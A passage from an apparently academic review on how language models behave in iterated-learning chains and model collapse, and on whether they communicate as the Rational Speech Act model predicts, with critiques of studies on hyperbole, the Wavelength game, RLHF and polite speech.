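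Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero and had the strongest attractors. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, presumably because looser instructions leave more room for a model's own tendencies. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer.

Testing only a single step would have missed some of these changes. Reading difficulty hardly changed after one step but changed greatly over a whole chain. When the models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. One likely reason is that a single-step test uses human-written text, whereas every later model in a chain reads another model's text and may respond to it differently.

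Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every condition, but their method finds one unless the final text depends fully on the starting text. An attractor strength of 1 means that the starting value no longer matters, but the final values can still vary widely. The method also assumes a single attractor. For positivity, the Llama 3 chains ended in two separate groups, so the estimated attractor could lie between them, where there are few texts.

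### From prompts to weights

In the telephone game and the light puzzle, every model had the same fixed weights and inherited only what was in its prompt. Training on another model's outputs can pass on far more text than fits in a prompt, and the outcome depends on which model each generation starts from. If developers start from the same base model each time, the prior stays fixed, as in Griffiths and Kalish's theory. But if they keep training one model on its own outputs, each generation's posterior becomes the next generation's prior.

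Even for ideal Bayesian samplers, the outcome depends on what each learner inherits. With a prior of 0.7 for hypothesis A, a chain keeps moving between A and B if each learner restarts from that prior. If each learner instead keeps its predecessor's beliefs, the chain eventually becomes certain of one hypothesis. Self-generated data leave those beliefs unchanged on average (the martingale property), so 70% of such chains end certain of A and 30% certain of B. The initial preference for A is therefore not amplified across the chains as a group, although each chain ends with only one hypothesis.

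Ren and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on its own answers over repeated rounds. In each round, the model wrote several answers to a question, another language model ranked them for helpfulness, and training favoured the best over the worst. The answers grew longer over the rounds. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth and kept helpfulness high, although too strong a preference for brevity made the answers much less helpful. The experiment shows that filtering answers can steer training, but it is weaker evidence that training amplified Llama's prior, because the ranking model may itself have preferred long answers and so caused the growth.

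### Model collapse as iterated learning

Model collapse is the loss of variety and quality that can occur when models train on model-written text. Rare words and phrasings tend to disappear first. One statistical explanation is that any finite sample misses some of them. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used iterated learning to predict which features of language would change and in what order.

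The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both released in 2023, over ten generations. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. These passages form a bottleneck about 1,000 times wider than in typical experiments with people, so the prior should take effect more slowly. The table gives the results for Llama 2 without a filter.

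| Prediction | Result after ten generations |
|---|---|
| Rare constructions disappear first | The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety, and the most common quarter kept 88% |
| Irregular word forms become regular | The share of regular forms among English test verbs rose from 62% to 87% |
| Constructions that depend on context disappear before basic syntax | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic syntax |
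| Compositionality rises and then falls | The score went from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then to 0.31 |
| The range of words narrows | The vocabulary fell from 28,412 words to 14,209 |

Guo and colleagues report that all five predictions held and that Mistral gave similar results. They acknowledge that other accounts also predict more regular forms and a narrower range of words. Their main measure of narrowing was the Zipf exponent, which describes how steeply frequency falls from common words to rare ones. The exponent fell from 1.07 to 0.82, but a lower exponent on its own means more even word frequencies, so the shrinking vocabulary is clearer evidence of narrowing.

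The order in which constructions disappeared may not be separate evidence either. Context-dependent constructions, such as rhetorical questions, tend to be rare, and rarer constructions tended to disappear sooner (frequency and survival time correlated at 0.73). An appendix also lists passives and comparatives as the last to disappear, after basic syntax, but in the experiment they disappeared before it.

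The researchers measured compositionality by checking whether sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. They regard its rise and fall as the critical test, because ordinary model collapse should produce only a decline. On their account, learning favours simple, regular text, which at first makes the language more systematic. But because the text never has to be understood, it keeps getting simpler until it no longer distinguishes meanings well.

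Removing irregularities from the starting text could also have caused the rise, so Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with artificial text that was already regular. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. A rise of 0.02 is weak support for the claim that iterated learning explains what ordinary collapse can't.

The filters had a larger effect. Keeping a random 70% of passages gave a final score of 0.33, about the same as no filter. Keeping the 70% that a larger model rated best for answering questions, consistency and summarising gave 0.48, and using a judge from a different model family gave nearly the same result. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the effect of a pressure to communicate. But the larger model's task was to rate passages, not to communicate with the smaller model. The filter may just have removed incoherent passages, and many theories would predict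 an improvement from that.

A bias can weaken as models train on one another's outputs. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B to prefer owls and then had them continue sequences of numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, then used its sequences to train the next fresh copy, and so on. On questions about choosing an animal, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% to 55.6% in the first generation and to 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. Vo and colleagues selected two of their three chains of models partly because the first model's outputs were mostly usable, so the rate of decay may not be typical.

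*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) studied seven other traits, including sycophancy and superstitious optimism, over repeated rounds of training. Vo and colleagues report that the traits mostly weakened or held steady, and that in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the writing deteriorated. Griffiths and Kalish's theory would predict this when every generation restarts from the same base model. A planted trait is part of the starting data, and its influence fades as the chain returns to the prior.

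### Languages that models invent

A language passed through a chain of language models should come to suit language models. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) tested this in *Searching for Structure* by giving pairs of Llama 3 70B agents a vocabulary of random syllables for pictures described in text. The pictures varied in shape, colour and number, with 27 combinations. The agents learned words for 15 of these from their prompts, then played a game in which a speaker named a picture and a listener had to identify it.

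The agents succeeded in about 70% of interactions in the first round, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Their words became more structured over four rounds, with similar words for similar pictures. In one language, words for two of something ended in "pepi". But the words often didn't indicate colour, so "sunupepi" could refer to a pair of shapes in either blue or orange. The words also grew longer, whereas people usually shorten theirs in such games.

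The researchers then ran six chains of eight generations. After one generation, the languages were much easier for the next agents to reproduce, as also happens with people. But the proportion of distinct words, used to measure how many words had only one meaning, fell from 71% to 52%, and communication did not improve. The agents always chose the most probable output, which may have encouraged repetition. The researchers also passed on only the more structured of each pair's two vocabularies, so the chains did not depend on the learners' biases alone.

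Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models and 15 mixed pairs. People's success rate rose from 52% to 80% over four rounds. On average, 84% of the words in people's languages were distinct, compared with 62% in the models' languages. The models' words were also longer and had a more fixed order. Mixed pairs communicated successfully about 66% of the time, and their languages were closer to people's than to the models' in length and variety.

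The structure that emerges between language models therefore suits models better than people in at least some respects, since it includes long and ambiguous words. The models had the vocabulary in their prompts, so they had little need for words that were easy to remember. When models worked with a person, the language shifted towards human preferences. Neither study taught people a language that had evolved between models, so neither directly measured how hard people find such languages. They can be hard even for other models. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language-model agents developed a language over 14 rounds before a newcomer replaced one of them, and some successful languages transferred to newcomers much better than others.

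### Does the Bayesian account predict more than accumulation?

In some cases, the Bayesian account predicts more than the direction of change, whereas anyone could predict that small biases accumulate without using Bayes's rule. It predicts that strong evidence should limit a bias, as it did in the light puzzle, and that a trait foreign to the base model should fade, as the preference for owls did. It also connects the outcome of a chain to biases that researchers can measure beforehand. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes such a case. Small neural networks learn monotone quantifiers such as "at least three", which remain true as the number rises, more easily than ones such as "an even number of". In chains of 300 generations that began with random quantifiers, the quantifiers became almost completely monotone.

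But a simpler rule could explain much of this. If each model copies its input imperfectly and moves it some way towards a default, planted traits will fade and chains will approach an attractor, without any hypotheses or posteriors. The straight-line formula that Perez and colleagues used describes such a process. The rise and fall in compositionality doesn't favour Bayes's rule either. Guo and colleagues predicted it from research on the competing pressures of learning and communication, and they concede that Ren and colleagues' theory, which predicts steady amplification, does not predict it.

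The Bayesian account also allows for different endings to a chain, because samplers and maximisers with the same prior can settle in different places. If researchers decide which kind of learner a language model is only after seeing the result, they can explain almost any outcome. For a stricter test, they could first measure the prior, for instance with the uninformative prompts that Cheng and colleagues used, and check separately whether the model is sampling. They could then predict, before running any chains, what share will end on each answer.

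## Do language models communicate as the Rational Speech Act model predicts?

In the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, speakers choose words by predicting how a listener will interpret them, and listeners work out what a speaker meant by considering what else the speaker could have said. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the model in 2012. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that listeners can infer more than a sentence literally means because they expect speakers to follow rules, such as being truthful and informative.

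### How the model works

Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out the basic version in three levels. At the bottom is the literal listener, L0, who takes an utterance u at face value and rules out every state of the world s in which it is false:

L0(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) × P(s)

Here the meaning function ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is true in state s and 0 if it is false, and P(s) is the prior. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so rescaling the values to add up to 1 turns them into probabilities.

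The pragmatic speaker, S1, knows the true state and chooses an utterance by its likely effect on L0:

S1(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(s | u) − C(u)])

The part in square brackets is the utterance's utility. It is high when u would lead L0 to the right state at a low cost C(u), which can represent the effort of saying a long phrase. The optimality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker favours the utterance with the highest utility. If α is close to 0, the speaker picks almost at random among the true utterances, and if it is very large, the speaker nearly always picks the best one.

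At the top, the pragmatic listener, L1, applies Bayes's rule with the speaker's choices as the likelihood:

L1(s | u) ∝ S1(u | s) × P(s)

Scontras and colleagues show that the formula for S1 contains three of Grice's maxims. A false utterance gives the true state a probability of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so S1 never chooses it (Quality). Among true utterances, S1 is more likely to choose informative ones (Quantity) and ones that take little effort to produce (Manner).

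The standard example is a game with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker must identify one of them using only the word "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". On hearing "blue", L0 assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the blue square and the blue circle. L1 also considers what else the speaker could have said. A speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, but no single word identifies the blue square. "Blue" and "square" are equally good for the blue square, so S1 says "blue" for it half the time whatever the value of α.

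For the blue circle, L0 would give the right object a probability of 0.5 after "blue" and 1 after "circle". With α at 1 and no costs, S1 therefore says "blue" a third of the time for the blue circle, compared with half the time for the blue square. On hearing "blue", L1 gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. Raising α to 4 makes S1 16 times as likely to say "circle" as "blue" for the blue circle, up from twice as likely, so "blue" becomes stronger evidence for the blue square.

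| α | S1 says "blue" for the blue square | S1 says "blue" for the blue circle | L1's probability for the blue square after "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

These predictions depend on the assumed word costs, the listener's prior and the speaker's vocabulary. If "circle" has a cost of log 2, the speaker is equally likely to say "circle" or "blue" for the blue circle, and L1 returns to giving each blue object a probability of 0.5 after hearing "blue". With α at 1 and no costs, L1 instead favours the circle if it expects speakers to mention the blue circle more than 1.5 times as often as the blue square. The inference also reverses if the speaker doesn't have the word "circle". The speaker must then say "blue" for the circle every time but still has two words for the blue square, so L1 gives the blue square a probability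 of only 1/3.

Anyone applying RSA to a language model therefore has to decide what each utterance is true of and what else the speaker might have said. These decisions are simple in a game with four words but not in ordinary language.

Researchers can use RSA in three ways when they study language models. They can measure how closely a language model's behaviour matches RSA's predictions. They can also fit RSA to that behaviour by estimating the values of its free parameters that best reproduce it, as the work on politeness does. Finally, they can use a program or a prompt to apply RSA's reasoning to the language model's own judgements, hoping to get better output. This last use doesn't describe the language model, and it can improve the output a lot even when the language model's behaviour matches RSA's predictions poorly.

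Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that theories in Grice's tradition rely on assumptions specific to people, and that RSA suits language models better because it is about optimising an outcome rather than evaluating truth. But RSA is closer to Grice than this suggests, since the basic model's literal listener assumes that utterances are true, and Scontras and colleagues present the model as a direct formalisation of Grice's ideas.

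### Describing furniture

Jian and Siddharth (2024), in *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, against RSA. They built 2,940 games from an existing set of furniture scenes. Each game had seven objects that varied in size, colour, type and orientation. They gave Llama a list of the objects and told it to describe one in as few words as possible. They then calculated the probability that Llama gave to each of many possible descriptions and compared it with the probability that S1 gave it.

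They used one set of alternative descriptions that Llama was most likely to write, and another made by a program that combined the objects' features in every possible way, from vague phrases to "a large, grey chair facing forwards". They also tried two meaning functions. One was a rule that rejected any description mentioning a feature the object lacked. The other was Llama's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the description fitted. The rule agreed with human labels 99.9% of the time on average, and Llama 97.3%.

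| Meaning function | Correlation of probabilities | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Llama's own judgement | 0.29 | 0.61 |

So the meaning function affected the ranking but had little effect on the probabilities. The choice of alternatives also mattered, as the match was closer for the descriptions built by the program than for Llama's own, where the rank correlations mostly lay between −0.25 and 0.5.

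Much of the rank correlation of 0.74 could come from Llama and RSA both ranking false descriptions below true ones, which takes no pragmatic reasoning. The program's set included descriptions of all seven objects, so many were false of the target. Llama's own descriptions were all attempts to describe the target, so ranking them depends more on how informative and brief they are, and Llama and RSA agreed poorly on that ranking.

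Jian and Siddharth found no clear evidence that Llama was a good pragmatic speaker. It tended to favour full, literal descriptions over economical ones. They tried six values of α between 0.2 and 3 and found the same general pattern. Changing α could not have altered the rankings within one game, because it raises every score to the same power.

The cost function is a bigger concern. The study's S1 divides the literal listener's probability by the length of the description. If length is the number of features mentioned, a one-feature description that fits two objects scores 1/2, while a three-feature description that fits only the target scores 1/3. The ambiguous description scores higher, and no value of α changes that. A speaker who wanted to be understood might well choose the longer one, so some of Llama's departures from RSA may have been sensible. The study had no human speakers to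 compare with, so we don't know whether people would have matched this version of RSA any better.

### Metaphor

The basic model can't explain why anyone would say "He is a whale" about a person, because S1 never says anything false. Kao, Bergen and Goodman (2014), in *Formalizing the Pragmatics of Metaphor Understanding*, dealt with this by giving the speaker a goal. A speaker may want to convey only that the person is large, even if a literal listener gets the species wrong. The pragmatic listener then infers the goal and the meaning together.

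Carenini, Bodot and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Behave (Almost) as Rational Speech Actors*, compared this kind of model with GPT-2 XL, released by OpenAI in 2019. As the listener, GPT-2 XL interpreted metaphors of the form "X is Y", with a restricted set of meanings and utterances. They report that RSA predicted its interpretations well. Elsewhere they write that GPT models "embody reasoning mechanisms that resemble" the RSA model. A good fit to outputs doesn't support this stronger claim, just as it didn't for Bayes's rule. A language model that agrees with RSA may also still disagree with people.

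Suozzi and Lebani compared models with people directly, without RSA. They compared the probabilities that models trained on Italian gave to human interpretations of metaphors and to implausible alternatives. The models partly matched people, and their performance depended on how conventional the expression was. We would expect this if a network had learned the meanings of familiar metaphors from text and was less able to work out new ones.

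### Exaggerated prices

Number words are a better test, because prices can be measured and RSA makes exact predictions about them. "It cost $10,000", said of a kettle, usually means that the kettle was too expensive. Kao and other colleagues published a model of this in 2014 as well. A speaker's meaning has two parts, the price s and the speaker's feeling about it, a. The goal g may be to convey the price, the feeling or both. The listener's formula becomes

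L1(s, a | u) ∝ Σ S1(u | s, a, g) × P(s) × P(a | s) × P(g)

where the sum runs over the three goals.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces hyperbole. Suppose kettles cost either $50 or $10,000, and only 1 in 1,000 costs $10,000. Buyers are annoyed by the price 10% of the time at $50 and always at $10,000. The three goals are equally likely, α is 1, and all utterances take equal effort.

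Suppose a buyer paid $50, is annoyed, and wants to convey only the annoyance. A literal listener would be certain of the annoyance after "$10,000" but would give it a probability of only 10% after "$50", so this buyer says "$10,000" with probability 1/1.1, or 0.91. With either of the other goals, the buyer has to say "$50". The pragmatic listener gives this explanation a weight of 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.91/3, or about 0.030, and gives the explanation that the kettle really cost $10,000 a weight of about 0.001. On hearing "$10,000", the pragmatic listener is therefore 97% sure that the kettle cost $50, and certain that the buyer is annoyed.

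Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, ran the original human experiments on GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024. Each prompt quoted a buyer's remark about the price of a kettle, watch or laptop and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the item cost a particular amount. The researchers sampled each answer ten times at temperature 1 and correlated the averages with the human judgements.

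The language models took the prices too literally. Only Claude was consistently more likely to infer exaggeration as the stated price rose, and its interpretations of the kettle's price were the closest to people's. People also tend to hear "$50" as roughly $50 and "$51" as exactly $51, an effect that linguists call the pragmatic halo. The language models instead interpreted round numbers more exactly than precise ones. A general expectation of round prices might explain this, because it would shift some probability from $51 towards $50.

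The language models also had trouble inferring the buyer's feelings. When the true price was known, people thought a buyer who exaggerated it was more likely to find the item expensive than one who stated it accurately. GPT-4o mini gave high probabilities in both cases. Gemini distinguished the two cases somewhat better, but its probabilities were also too high. Claude showed the opposite pattern to people.

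RSA needs a prior over prices and a probability of annoyance at each price, so Tsvilodub and colleagues asked the language models for these too. The answers correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 for prices and 0.78 to 0.97 for annoyance. When the researchers put a language model's own priors into the RSA formulas, the predictions correlated above 0.9 with human judgements, but at most 0.64 with the same language model's direct answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the language models have the relevant knowledge but don't reason with it as people do.

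That comparison favoured people, because the researchers tuned the RSA calculation's two free parameters to the human judgements. One parameter set the penalty for using precise numbers, and the other flattened the predicted probabilities. The researchers did not also tune them to the language models' answers, so they could not tell whether the models followed an RSA rule with different parameter values. The tuning could explain some of the difference between 0.64 and 0.9, but probably not all of it.

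The same study also tried adding RSA to the language models. In one version, the prompt included a worked example about a toaster, with reasoning about the speaker's goals and typical prices. Other versions included reasoning about only the goals or only the typical prices. Finally, the researchers asked each language model how likely a speaker would be to say each price, and used the answers to run the full RSA calculation. The table shows correlations with human judgements.

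| Method | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Example with goals and typical prices | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Example with goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Example with typical prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| RSA calculation on the model's own estimates | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

A reminder of what toasters normally cost worked better than the complete example, which should have done best if the RSA reasoning itself were what helped. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the complete example asked whether the buyer thought the toaster expensive, while the shorter ones asked about its price, as the test did. Still, an improvement from an RSA-style prompt is weak evidence that a language model has started to reason as RSA describes. The calculation in the last row did best for two of the three models and about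 as well as the best prompt for Gemini, though its parameters were again tuned to people. It did worse than the version that used only the models' priors, which suggests that the models' estimates of what speakers would say were less human-like than their estimates of prices. The models may therefore lack some knowledge about speakers as well as the reasoning RSA describes.

Others have combined the two approaches in similar ways. *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models* (2022) had GPT-3 identify the hidden variables in a psychological model of metaphor before choosing a paraphrase, so that its general knowledge could supply what researchers would otherwise have to specify by hand for every metaphor. In *(RSA)2*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025) extended RSA to account for a speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as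 irony.

### Guessing and giving clues

A larger test of adding RSA to language models used the party game Wavelength. The speaker sees two opposite concepts and a target between 0 and 100, and gives a short clue. The listener sees the concepts and the clue, then guesses the number. For instance, if 0 is "hot" and 100 is "cold", "early winter" is a good clue for 70. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) covers 100 such problems, with data from 708 people. For each problem, participants and the researchers wrote about six clues, other people's guesses decided which was best, and forty people guessed the number from that clue.

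The researchers tested four families of open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, and three commercial systems: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. As listeners, the largest models came close to human accuracy, measured by the distance between the average guess and the target. In most families, the best model had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses, even without step-by-step reasoning. This result is much better than the one for number words, though the task is different and most of the models are newer.

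People gave a wider range of answers to the same clue than the models, which usually put most of their probability on a few numbers. The researchers measured this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which combines how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

Adding RSA made the listeners no more accurate. The program treated the language model's guesses as L0, generated alternative clues that a speaker might have given, and calculated L1. Replacing the alternative clues with ones from a stronger or weaker model made little difference, so the researchers think it more likely that the guesses were too concentrated for RSA to change than that the clues were poor. If L0 gives 98% to one number and 2% to the next, the alternative clues would have to point to the first number 49 times as strongly as to the second before L1 gave the two numbers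 equal probability.

Another possibility is that the language models were already reasoning pragmatically. When they wrote out their reasoning, they often compared the clue with others the speaker might have given, much as L1 does. But if RSA fails to improve a listener, we can't tell from that whether the listener already uses it.

Such tasks may not require reasoning about a speaker's mind. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding* (2022) tested language models on seven kinds of pragmatic language with multiple-choice questions. It assumed that these networks have no explicit, symbolic representation of mental states, so testing them can show whether pragmatic ability is possible without the belief updates that RSA describes. According to *On the Same Wavelength?*, studies of this type have generally found that large models are accurate and make some of the same errors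 as people. This counts against the idea that only explicit RSA reasoning could produce such answers, but it doesn't rule out something equivalent in the networks' activations.

RSA helped much more with giving clues. The language model first wrote 32 candidates, and the program then chose among them using

S1(u | s) ∝ S0(u | s) × L0(s | u)

where S0 is the probability that the model gives to clue u for target s, and L0 is the probability that the same model, as a listener, would guess s from u. On a scale from "short" to "long" with a target of 60, Qwen3 32B's direct answer was "jeans", which people placed at 84 on average. With RSA, it chose "novella", which they placed at 49. The human clue, "Hollywood movie", scored 59.

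The next table shows the average distance between the guess and the target when different listeners judged Qwen's clues. Lower is better.

| Listener | Direct | Direct with RSA | Step-by-step | Step-by-step with RSA | Human clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.4 | 7.7 | 12.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.2 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 15.5 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

RSA made Qwen's clues better than people's when Qwen was the judge, but when people judged, only about half of the improvement remained and the human clues were clearly best. This makes sense, because RSA picked clues that Qwen could easily interpret, and Qwen doesn't always interpret clues as people do. The improvement with human judges is still good evidence that Qwen without RSA didn't fully adapt its clues to the listener.

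Part of the benefit may come simply from choosing among many candidates. Results improved when the program had 32 clues to choose from instead of 10. The human clues had also been selected, using real people's guesses, so they show what people can do with some help rather than what a typical player would say.

### Feedback training as an internal listener

The program in the Wavelength study weighs each candidate by how a listener would interpret it. Nguyen (2023) argues in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers* that one common form of training builds a similar process into the network's weights.

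A speaker with unlimited time could consider every possible utterance and choose the one most likely to convey the intended meaning. Real speakers can't, so Nguyen describes a "bounded pragmatic speaker" with two parts. A base speaker proposes plausible utterances, and an internal listener predicts how the real listener would understand them. For an intention z and a context c,

S(u | z, c) ∝ S_base(u | z, c) × L_internal(z | u, c)

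This has the same form as the Wavelength formula. Like the cost term in RSA, the base speaker makes awkward or unusual utterances less likely.

The training in question is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a language model's replies, and a reward function learns to predict the ratings. Further training then pushes the language model towards replies with high predicted ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If R(u) is the reward for reply u, S₀ is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is

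S(u) ∝ S₀(u) × exp(R(u)/β)

Nguyen treats S₀ as the base speaker and exp(R(u)/β) as the internal listener. Suppose the original model writes a rambling summary 80% of the time and a concise one 20% of the time, and the reward for the concise one is 2 points higher. The trained model should then write the concise summary 65% of the time if β is 1, and 93% of the time if β is 0.5. Lowering β weakens the penalty and gives the reward more influence, so 1/β has a role like that of α.

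Nguyen compares the result to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking. Weighing every candidate reply against a listener is slow, but training produces a network that approximates the outcome without repeating the process for each reply.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that a trained chatbot contains a model of its listener. The same formula holds for any reward, including one for computer code that passes its tests, which involves no listener. Nguyen also shows that every language model counts as a bounded pragmatic speaker if it serves as both the base speaker and the listener. This is because squaring the model's probabilities changes them, as a temperature of 0.5 would, but leaves the top choice the same. Since this description fits every language model, we can't test it by checking whether a particular model fits.

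The Rational Speech Act model is more useful for diagnosing failures. A poor reply might mean that the base speaker never proposed a good one, the internal listener misjudged the candidates, or the search missed the best of them. Researchers can separate the first two by sampling several replies and having a person choose among them. If the person's choice is much better than the language model's default reply, that points to a fault in the internal listener, because good candidates were available. The Wavelength results fit this diagnosis to some extent, since Qwen's candidates included much better clues than the ones it gave by default.

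Nguyen considers the reward function a poor model of a listener. It predicts how well a reply serves one intention, but not what else a reader might take from it. A score of 6 out of 10 doesn't show whether a summary was too long or inaccurate. The reward function also reflects a rater's immediate reaction, not what happens when someone acts on the reply. Because a single score combines everything raters like, it can't separate being informative from being pleasant, a distinction the politeness version of RSA tries to make.

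## Can a model of polite speech measure how chatbots weigh truth against kindness?

Telling the truth often conflicts with being kind. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) extends the RSA model to cover this conflict. The modelled speaker wants to inform the listener, make the listener feel good, and appear to balance those two goals in a particular way.

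Suppose a baker asks a friend about a cake that the friend would give one star out of five. The friend could say "It was terrible", which is informative but unkind, or "It was amazing", which is kind but false. "It wasn't amazing" is true, but vaguer than "terrible" and less pleasing than "amazing", so neither the goal of informing the baker nor the goal of being kind seems to favour it. Yoon and colleagues propose that people choose such remarks to show that they care about both honesty and feelings.

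### How the polite-speech model works

The literal listener, L0, works as in basic RSA. The first-order speaker, S1, has only the first two goals, and a parameter φ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between them:

U₁(u) = φ × log L0(s | u) + (1 − φ) × V₀(u)

V₀(u) is the average rating L0 expects after hearing u. S1 only tries to inform when φ is 1 and only tries to please when φ is 0.

The pragmatic listener, L1, doesn't know how the speaker balances the two goals, so L1 infers φ and the true rating together. When the speaker says "amazing", L1 has to consider both that the cake was good and that the speaker was being nice. "Terrible" is easier to interpret, because a speaker who was being nice wouldn't have said it.

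The second-order speaker, S2, chooses words by predicting what L1 will infer:

S2(u | s) ∝ exp(α × U(u))

U(u) = ω_inf × log L1(s | u) + ω_soc × V₁(u) + ω_pre × log L1(φ | u) − C(u)

The three utility weights, ω, add up to 1. The first sets how much S2 values leading L1 to the true rating, and the second how much S2 values leading L1 to expect a high one. The third, the presentational weight, sets how much S2 values leading L1 to believe in a particular φ, which is the balance S2 wants to project. This balance need not match S2's own weights, so a speaker could give no weight to informing and still try to seem honest.

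The next table applies this to the cake. The listener's beliefs are invented and all remarks are assumed to take equal effort to say, but the weights (0.36, 0.11 and 0.54) are the ones Yoon and colleagues fitted to people who were told to be both informative and kind.

| Remark | L1's probability for one star | Average rating L1 expects | L1's probability that the speaker cares about both | Utility with three goals | Utility with informing and pleasing only |
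|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −1.16 | 0.45 |
| "not amazing" | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 | −0.44 | 0.41 |
| "amazing" | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.2 | −1.26 | 0.60 |

With three goals, "not amazing" has the highest utility, and S2 produces it about 92% of the time if α is 4. The last column uses the weights (0.54 and 0.46) from a version of the model without the third goal, and "not amazing" ranks last there.

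### How people balance the goals

Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in an online experiment. Each person read 12 short scenarios in which someone asked a speaker for an opinion of their work, such as a poem. Each scenario gave the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and the speaker's goal, which was to be informative, to be kind, or both. The participant then chose what the speaker would say from eight possible remarks, each combining "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

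People with both goals used more negation for bad work than people with only one. Their favourite remark for the worst work was "wasn't terrible", which is further from the truth than "wasn't amazing". These are the fitted values:

| Goal | ω_inf | ω_soc | ω_pre | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

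The presentational weight was the largest whichever goal people were given, although the instructions never mentioned appearances. Even people told only to be informative projected a roughly even balance between informing and pleasing. But the weights can't be read as shares of a person's concern, because the informational and presentational terms are measured in log probabilities and the social term in rating points.

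Yoon and colleagues also fitted six simpler versions of the model, each without one or two of the goals. The full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices, but a version without the social goal explained 96%. The researchers therefore compared the models using Bayes factors, which measure how probable the data are under one model relative to another, averaged over each model's possible parameter values. The averaging penalises models that could have fitted almost any data. The data were at least 50,000 times more probable under the full model than under the next best.

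The fitted φ depends heavily on which goals the model includes. Without the social goal, φ for people told to be kind falls from 0.37 to 0.04. A value of φ therefore means little unless the researcher has good reason to include those three goals and no others.

### Fitting the model to chatbots

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025, revised in 2026) gave language models the same kind of scenario. They used 13 kinds of work, including cakes, poems and presentations, and replaced the hearts with one to five stars, which they thought were closer to the online reviews in training data. The model chose one of the eight remarks, listed in random order. Some prompts asked what a character would say, and others asked "What should I say?" or "What would you say?"

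The researchers also needed to know what each remark meant to the language model. They asked a separate yes/no question, such as whether the speaker thought the cake was "not amazing", 52 times for each combination of remark and rating. They estimated the probability that the remark was true of that rating as

(number of "yes" answers + 1) / (52 + 2)

A remark that never got a "yes" therefore still has a probability of 1/54, or about 2%. Because this probability isn't zero, the polite-speech model can account for white lies, which basic RSA rules out.

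To fit the model, the researchers turned each language model's choices into counts totalling 104 for each star rating. If it chose "not good" for one-star work 32.3% of the time, they recorded 34 counts for that phrase. They began with a uniform prior over φ, α and the three weights. The posterior can't be calculated exactly, so a program drew thousands of samples from it, and the researchers reported the averages.

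### Reasoning and instructions

The closed models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When given no explicit goal, they mostly projected informativeness. Compared with no reasoning, φ was about 0.23 higher with a low reasoning budget and 0.21 higher with a medium one. The informational weight also rose for the Anthropic and OpenAI models, but none of the three weights changed significantly for Google's Gemini models. An earlier version of the paper, *Inside you are many wolves*, stated more generally that reasoning models favour informing over pleasing.

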